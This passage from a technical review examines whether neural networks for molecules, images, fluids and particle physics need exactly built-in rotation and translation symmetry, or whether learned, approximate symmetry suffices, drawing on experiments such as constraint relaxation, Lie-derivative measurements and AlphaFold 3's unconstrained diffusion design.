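If the right solution is θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 and training starts with θ₁ smaller than θ₂, the network gets stuck in a second minimum, with a high loss, on the wrong side of the line. Xie and Smidt produced this with a network trained to imitate another of the same design. When they removed the constraint, the loss fell again and reached the global minimum. The symmetry error rose along the way and returned to zero at the end. The final weights were those of the right solution with the neurons in a different order, for example with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). These weights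 compute the same symmetric function, but the original constraint doesn't allow them.

The experiment is tiny, and removing the constraint solved the problem only sometimes. The theory covers symmetries that permute neurons, and Xie and Smidt don't know how to extend it to tensor products, so it doesn't show that potentials such as MACE have such traps. A better optimizer doesn't remove the traps. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares Adam and Muon and notes that the choice of optimizer can change which solution training reaches but not the set of minima.

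The practical remedy is to relax the constraint during training and restore it before use. Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, add an unconstrained term to the network's equivariant layers,

output = f_eq(x) + λ f_free(x),

raise λ from 0 to 1 in the first half of training and lower it to 0 in the second. The finished network is exactly equivariant. The drawback is that the free terms can need several times as many weights as the layers they assist.

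Michaeli and colleagues instead add one extra input, a pattern p fixed in the laboratory frame. They multiply p by a factor λ, which falls to zero by the end of training, and add the result to the coordinates of the points. While λ is positive, the network can use p to detect the orientation of the points. They prove that the network's symmetry error is at most proportional to λ, so the error is zero once λ is. The table compares the two methods on four constrained networks. The first three classify ModelNet40 shapes and the last predicts the motion of charged particles.

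| Network | Always constrained | Free terms, then removed | Extra input, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VN-PointNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| VN-DGCNN, accuracy | 88.3% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Rapidash, accuracy | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| SEGNN, squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | 44.3 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

On VN-PointNet, the free terms raised the number of weights from 2 million to 9 million and the time per epoch from 28 to 98 seconds, while the extra input added almost nothing to either. But VN-PointNet is the only network in the table that improved by clearly more than the spread between training runs, so relaxation seems to help mainly weak constrained networks. The reason for the gain is uncertain. Michaeli and colleagues found that learning the strength of the signal mattered most, and that with a learned strength the schedule for λ was hardly needed.

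An exact constraint can also do harm when the network is too small. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, consider a model that must learn the dot product of two random directions, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, but has room for only two products. An unconstrained model can learn x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores one axis and leaves a mean squared error of 1/9. A rotation-invariant model must treat the three axes alike, so with two products it can only output a constant, which leaves an error of 1/3. The best model of this size therefore breaks a symmetry of the task, and neither more data nor longer training will change that.

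An attention head has the same limit, because it compares two points through a fixed number of products. Chlon and Chlon trained heads to reproduce a rotation-invariant similarity with a squared-error loss. The trained heads were symmetric only with 1, 4, 9 or 16 products, the sizes that fit complete angular orders (1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on). The remedies are to choose one of these sizes or supply invariant inputs such as distances. With sharply focused softmax attention, completing the orders wasn't enough, and asymmetric heads beat the best symmetric ones at 16 of 20 sizes.

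### Softening the constraint

A designer who suspects that a symmetry holds only approximately can build it in as a preference. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) did this with residual pathway priors, which make each layer the sum of an equivariant part and a free part. The relaxation methods use the same sum, but here the free part stays after training. A penalty (in statistical terms, a prior) pulls the free weights towards zero more strongly than the others, so the network uses them only where they are needed to fit the data.

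Relaxed group convolutions, from Wang, Walters and Yu, loosen the weights inside the layer. Take a layer with one feature for each of the four quarter-turn orientations. In an exact group convolution, the weight that connects orientation h to orientation g depends only on the turn between them, g⁻¹h. The relaxed version is

Ψ(g, h) = Σ wₗ(h) Ψₗ(g⁻¹h),

summed over a few filters l, usually three. The extra factors w(h) can make one orientation count more than another, as a steady wind from one side would require. If they are equal for all four orientations, the layer is exactly symmetric again, and a penalty on their differences keeps it close to that.

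Michaeli and colleagues tested several of these options on simulated smoke. The smoke's sources and the directions of the buoyant force are symmetric under quarter-turns, but the buoyancy's strength depends on where the smoke enters, which slightly breaks the symmetry. The networks predicted the flow 20 steps ahead, either at later times or in new simulations. RSteer is a relaxed network of the kind that Wang, Walters and Yu introduced.

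| Network | Symmetry of the finished network | Error, later times (× 10⁻²) | Error, new simulations (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2CNN | exact | 81.2 | 59.8 |
| RSteer | approximate | 79.4 | 58.0 |
| E2CNN with an extra input, kept | approximate | 79.6 | 58.5 |
| E2CNN with an extra input, then removed | exact | 79.8 | 58.2 |

The relaxed networks lowered the error by only 2% to 3%, and the exact network that trained with a temporary extra input did almost as well. So the constraint probably did most of its harm during training, and the asymmetry of the smoke mattered little. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) treats symmetry as a constraint that training tightens gradually and can leave partly loose. In predicting a running person's movement from motion capture data, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 33.9, gradual tightening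 to exact symmetry gave 32.6, and stopping at approximate symmetry gave 23.8. Here, by contrast, the finished model needed the looser constraint, probably because gravity gives human movement a vertical direction.

Choosing how far to loosen each layer takes many trial runs. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (RECM), Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) instead learn the strength α of each layer's free part during training. They prove that the final α is at most proportional to the distance between the layer's data and a fully rotated version of them, so if the data are symmetric, α goes to zero and the layer becomes equivariant. RECM had the lowest error on the running task, 22.6. On ModelNet40, it raised VN-PointNet's accuracy on randomly rotated shapes from 68% to 80%, and every free part vanished. On aligned shapes, accuracy reached 90% and some free parts remained.

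In *Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers*, Smets, Bellaard and Wils (2026) design a network that shows how much symmetry it has learned. The network receives several geometric quantities, some of which change under a shift, rotation or scaling. Training adds noise of a learned strength to each quantity and penalizes too little noise, so only the useful quantities stay clean. If an object's position ends up very noisy, the network has become insensitive to shifts.

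All these methods learn the asymmetry of the training set, whether it comes from a fact about the world, such as gravity, or from the way the files were prepared. Michaeli and colleagues measured the risk with a version of Rapidash that receives each object's pose as an input and keeps that input after training. It scored 88.0% on aligned ModelNet40 shapes, compared with 83.7% for the strict version. On shapes with an extra rotation that the pose input didn't record, it scored 14.8%, compared with 83.6% for the strict version.

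## When is approximate symmetry enough?

Several networks in the last section broke a symmetry because the task broke it too. Most unconstrained networks break symmetries that their tasks obey exactly, yet many work well. One reason is that a task may need its symmetry only locally, and researchers use "local" in two senses.

A symmetry can be local, meaning that it matters only for small transformations. A classifier should give a photograph of a cat the same label when the photograph is shifted by half a pixel or tilted by three degrees, but it rarely receives upside-down photographs of cats.

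A symmetry can also hold in small parts of an input when it doesn't hold for the whole. A river flows one way, but its small eddies point in all directions, so the training data for a network that works on small patches includes many orientations without any augmentation. Similarly, Lawrence and colleagues found that whole molecules in QM9 had a preferred pose, while small groups of atoms had a much weaker one.

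### How fast the answer changes

For small transformations, the natural measure is a rate of change. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform the input by a tiny amount t, turn the output back, and divide the change by t:

Lf(x) = lim (ρ(gₜ)⁻¹f(gₜx) − f(x)) / t, as t goes to 0.

The transformation gₜ might be a shift by t pixels or a rotation by t degrees. The error measure is the square of this Lie derivative, averaged over many images and divided by the number of outputs. If the derivative is zero for every input and every direction of change, the network is exactly equivariant, because large shifts and rotations are made up of small ones.

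A rate measured only on typical inputs guarantees much less. In the two-atom model, the rate is zero for a vertical bond. If every bond in the test data is vertical, the model looks perfectly symmetric, even though a quarter-turn changes the predicted energy by the full 10 meV.

The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so a network's equivariance error splits into contributions from its layers. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so its output shifts with the image. Much of the shift error in convolutional networks came from the steps that shrink the image and from the nonlinear functions between convolutions.

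The cause is aliasing. A grid of pixels can't represent patterns finer than two pixels per cycle, so finer patterns show up as false coarse ones. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between black and white, shrinking it by keeping every second pixel makes it all black, but shifting the row by one pixel first makes it all white. Nonlinear functions cause the same problem by creating patterns too fine for the grid, as EquiformerV2's activation function did on its grid of points on a sphere.

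Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had smaller shift errors, and at equal accuracy these errors did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and vision Transformers, which have no comparable symmetry built in. The pattern was the same for rotation and shear. An anti-aliasing filter reduced the shift error of one convolutional network, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't show that a smaller symmetry error improves accuracy.

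A large pretrained Transformer, fine-tuned on handwritten digits rotated to arbitrary angles, misclassified 1.14% of them. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%. The Transformer, which had to learn the symmetry, was more accurate than several of these networks, but the best of them made 40% fewer errors than it did.

The error was also larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on tissue slides and retinal scans. Convolutional networks and Transformers had similar gaps, so convolution did not reduce the increase. Gruver and colleagues concluded that many real problems need only approximate and local symmetry, and that exact constraints are still useful where a task requires exactness or extrapolation. Their example was rotation invariance for molecules, where PET has since done better than they expected.

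### Looking inside the network

Results for hidden layers are more mixed. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, compared the hidden features of six image classifiers and found convolutional networks more symmetric than Transformers under both shifts and rotations. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns outputs, because a network's output can be nearly symmetric even when its hidden features are far from it, as in VoxMol. Across the six classifiers, shift symmetry correlated with accuracy, almost perfectly at the last layer. Rotation symmetry in the hidden features did not, probably because most photographs are the right way up.

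Hidden-layer scores need care because nobody knows in advance how hidden features should transform. For example, a filter can detect vertical edges by subtracting the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right. If the image is rotated by a half-turn, the filter's output also rotates by a half-turn and changes sign. This change follows a fixed rule, but a measure that accounts only for the rotation will report a large error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that Gruver and colleagues' measure fails in this way on networks that are exactly equivariant by construction.

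Their own score measures whether examples with similar features in a layer still have similar features after the transformation. A score of 1 doesn't prove exact symmetry, but a score below 1 rules it out if the transformation acts on the features as a rotation or reflection. By this score, augmentation usually made the internal features of ordinary networks more symmetric.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance, where features change predictably as the image is transformed, separately from invariance, where they stay the same. In the deepest layer of a small convolutional network, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

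### AlphaFold 3 drops the frames

AlphaFold 2 gave every amino acid in a protein its own set of axes, called a frame, and moved the frames into place with rotation-equivariant operations. AlphaFold 3 has no frames and no equivariant layers. It generates atom coordinates by diffusion. In training, the network learns to recover structures from copies with random noise added to the coordinates. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

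Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, give practical reasons for dropping AlphaFold 2's frames and built-in symmetry. Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had only modestly affected its accuracy. Frames suit chains of amino acids, but AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, ions and drug molecules, for which frames would have added a lot of complexity. They found that the network didn't need built-in rotation or translation symmetry, and left it out to keep the design simple. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2, but too much else had changed to isolate the effect of removing built-in symmetry.

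Two training methods replace the built-in symmetry. The first is augmentation by random rotations and shifts. During initial training, each structure in a batch supplies 48 noisy samples for the diffusion module, so the module is trained on many orientations. The second is alignment in the loss, which is described in *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025), a paper that fine-tunes a model of this type. The program rotates and shifts the true structure onto the predicted one before comparing them, so the loss measures errors in shape but not in orientation.

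Alignment makes the task easier because noise hides the orientation. Suppose two atoms are 2 Å apart, the bond can point in any direction, and the noisy atoms are also 2 Å apart. Many true bond directions could have produced this noisy input. Under a plain squared-error loss, the best prediction averages over them, which shortens the bond. With noise of 0.2 Å in each coordinate, the best prediction is 2% too short, and with noise of 1 Å it is 46% too short. If the program first aligns the true bond to the noisy one, the best prediction has the right length.

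In *Matching the Optimal Denoiser in Point Cloud Diffusion with (Improved) Rotational Alignment*, Daigavane, Vani and colleagues (2025) analyze rotational alignment for any set of points. Aligning the true structure to the noisy one replaces the average over orientations with the single most likely orientation, which gives nearly the same result when the noise is small. The researchers derived corrections for the difference, but these hardly helped at low noise, and they conclude that alignment is often good enough at the noise levels that matter most for training.

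### Any pose will do

The orientation of a finished structure carries no information. Abramson and colleagues, for example, superimpose a predicted binding site on the true one before scoring the position of a drug molecule. It therefore does no harm if the network produces some orientations more often than others. Small differences in shape between orientations also matter little if all the shapes are plausible. Chaitanya Joshi makes this argument in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, an essay on molecular modelling.

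Errors also have little chance to build up in a sampler. The fine-tuned models in *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* take 20 steps, whereas a nanosecond of molecular dynamics can take two million. At each step the network predicts the clean structure again, so it can correct earlier mistakes. The sampler also rotates the structure randomly before every step, so no direction in space is favored for long. Random rotations disturbed energy conservation in Langer and colleagues' water simulations, but a sampler doesn't need to conserve energy.

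But the predicted orientation can't be arbitrary at every step, because each step moves the atoms part of the way from their noisy positions to the predicted ones. If atom A is at −1 and atom B is at +1 on a line, and the network predicts the right molecule rotated by 180 degrees, with A at +1 and B at −1, then moving halfway to the prediction puts both atoms at 0. A loss that aligns the true structure to the prediction doesn't penalize this rotation.

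*Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) shows that losses with alignment teach the network a different target from the one the sampler requires. The model then generates some shapes too often and others too rarely, and the paper finds that later patches to the sampler don't fully correct this.

### What later generators chose

Other developers kept AlphaFold 3's approach. *ODesign* (2025), a model for designing molecules that bind to given partners, tested a variant that kept the known partner fixed and measured errors relative to it. This should have given the network more information about where the new molecule belongs, but aligning the whole complex gave a significantly lower validation loss. *BridgeDock* (2026), which predicts how molecules bind, starts from the protein's unbound structure instead of pure noise, but still augments with random rotations and shifts and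 aligns the true structure before computing the loss. Joshi lists two more unconstrained generators, Apple's Molecular Conformer Fields and the All-atom Diffusion Transformers.

Xu and colleagues instead treat the symmetry exactly, but in the loss and the sampler. At every step they remove the part of the predicted movement that would shift or turn the whole molecule, leaving only changes in its shape. The network can then predict any overall rotation without affecting the result, so it has less to learn. In a plane where only the distance from the centre matters, their sampler moves points only inwards and outwards. Circles farther out are longer, so an ordinary random walk drifts outwards, and the sampler has to add this drift to get the right distribution.

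The method beat both ordinary diffusion and alignment on small molecules and on proteins. With it, a version of Proteína with 60 million weights outperformed the standard version with 200 million. This is the best evidence here that a generator can gain from exact symmetry. It isn't specifically evidence for equivariant layers, since the method works with an ordinary network and augmentation.

### Turbulent flow and particle tracks

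A flow between two walls has preferred directions, even though the laws of fluid motion have none. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), McConkey, Balla and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct fine detail in such a flow from a coarse version. The networks learned part of the rotation symmetry without data augmentation, because the eddies in the data already point in many directions. They learned it faster from data in the middle of the channel than from data near the walls, where the flow is more strongly directional.

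Symmetry errors were also smaller for smaller eddies, down to the finest detail in the input. This fits the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's hypothesis that the small motions in a strongly turbulent flow have no preferred direction even when the large ones do. The test isn't conclusive, since small eddies also carry less energy.

McConkey and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that exactly respects the 24 rotations of a cube. The networks in the table were trained on the middle of the channel. The Reynolds number measures how turbulent a flow is. All errors are in thousandths.

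| Network | Weights | Symmetry error | Loss, same flow | Loss, 5 times the Reynolds number | Loss, near the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79 million | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary, augmented | 1.79 million | 2.0 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Exactly symmetric | 0.25 million | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The exact network had the lowest loss on all three flows. Its lead over the augmented network was 6% on the familiar flow and about 2% on the two unfamiliar ones, so the losses in the table don't support McConkey and colleagues' claim that the lead grows on unfamiliar flows. A better argument for the exact network is that it needed a seventh as many weights and took about the same time to train.

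A large symmetry error can be harmless, as it was in training near the wall. Augmentation cut the ordinary network's symmetry error there from 17 to 5.5, but its loss on the same flow stayed at 5.7. The walls were in the same place in training and testing, so the test did not depend on how the network treated a rotated flow.

In particle physics, Domina and colleagues examined PoLAr-MAE, an unconstrained network for liquid-argon neutrino detectors. A charged particle leaves a trail of points, and the network labels each point as part of a track, an electron shower or one of two rarer kinds of electron trail. The network was trained on randomly rotated events. Rotating an event usually left the labels unchanged, and those that did change were mostly on small structures that the network already classified unreliably.

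A classifier picks the label with the highest probability, so a small error in symmetry can change the label only when the top probabilities are close. If rotation moves a probability by 0.05, a point with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two classes keeps its label, while one with 0.52 and 0.48 can switch. Physicists could therefore rotate inputs as a check that takes little compute, and distrust any label that changes.

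### Two conditions

These cases suggest that approximate symmetry is enough when the symmetry error is well below the total error and no later step accumulates or exploits it.

Because errors combine as squares, removing a symmetry error that is half of the total error lowers the total by only 13%. PET's symmetry errors for energies and direct forces are below a third of the total. A symmetry error is hard to judge on its own. *EquiVLA* (2026) reports a symmetry error of 7.75 for GR00T N1.5, an unconstrained robot-control model, and 0.28 after building in symmetry under eight rotations. Whether 7.75 was too much depends on the model's other errors and on how well the robot can correct a bad movement. These errors also have to be measured on the inputs the model will receive in practice, because symmetry errors grow on unfamiliar inputs.

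The condition on later steps is needed because some calculations cancel the other errors. For example, the energy difference between two orientations of the same molecule should be zero. Any error that doesn't depend on orientation cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the symmetry error. Similarly, if physicists used PoLAr-MAE's labels to test whether some particles prefer a direction, labels that change with direction could create a false preference.

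| Case | Symmetry error well below total? | Later step that accumulates or exploits it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, liquid water | yes | no, the effects average out | no measurable harm |
| PET, lone water molecule | no | yes, a false torque acts at every step | the rotation axis drifts |
| PET, cubic titanium | probably | yes, relaxation follows the false stress | the crystal leaves its cubic form |
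| Particle labels | mostly | no | only doubtful labels change |
| AlphaFold 3, mirror-image peptides | no | no | wrong handedness about half the time |
| Electron wavefunctions | not at issue | yes, training lowers the energy by breaking the symmetry | the wrong state |

The conditions fit all six cases, but this is a weak test because they came partly from the same cases. In liquid water, the most informative case, the molecules keep turning, so the false torques don't push them steadily one way, however many steps the simulation takes. The flow near the wall shows that the conditions are stricter than necessary, since a network with a large symmetry error can still do well if its input is never rotated.

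### Simulation and generation

Joshi considers built-in symmetry still worthwhile for simulation and property prediction, because data are often limited and the energy has to vary smoothly. For generation, Joshi expects researchers to move away from it, because ordinary Transformers run faster on current hardware and so can train for many more steps on the same budget. The noisy intermediate structures also have no physical meaning to preserve.

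The strongest objection came from Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam, whose group found that equivariant denoisers scaled better than non-equivariant ones with the same number of weights. Joshi replies that it would be fairer to compare them at equal computing or training time, and concedes that the best choice may depend on the problem. This is a good point, since equivariant layers often need more computing per weight, but it applies less to the result of Xu and colleagues, whose exact method doesn't require slower layers.

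The other half of Joshi's division is also uncertain. Researchers at Orbital Materials, which develops the Orb models, objected that a network can learn a smooth energy without equivariant features, and Joshi accepted that this may be possible. Simulations of liquid water with PET support their objection.

Approximate symmetry is enough for a generator that has to produce one good structure, or for a simulation of a liquid. A generator that has to produce each shape at its correct frequency, for example to calculate how often a protein is open or closed, can't tolerate the distortion that Xu and colleagues describe. Abramson and colleagues say that repeated samples from AlphaFold 3 don't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution, so the model isn't a test of that kind of task.
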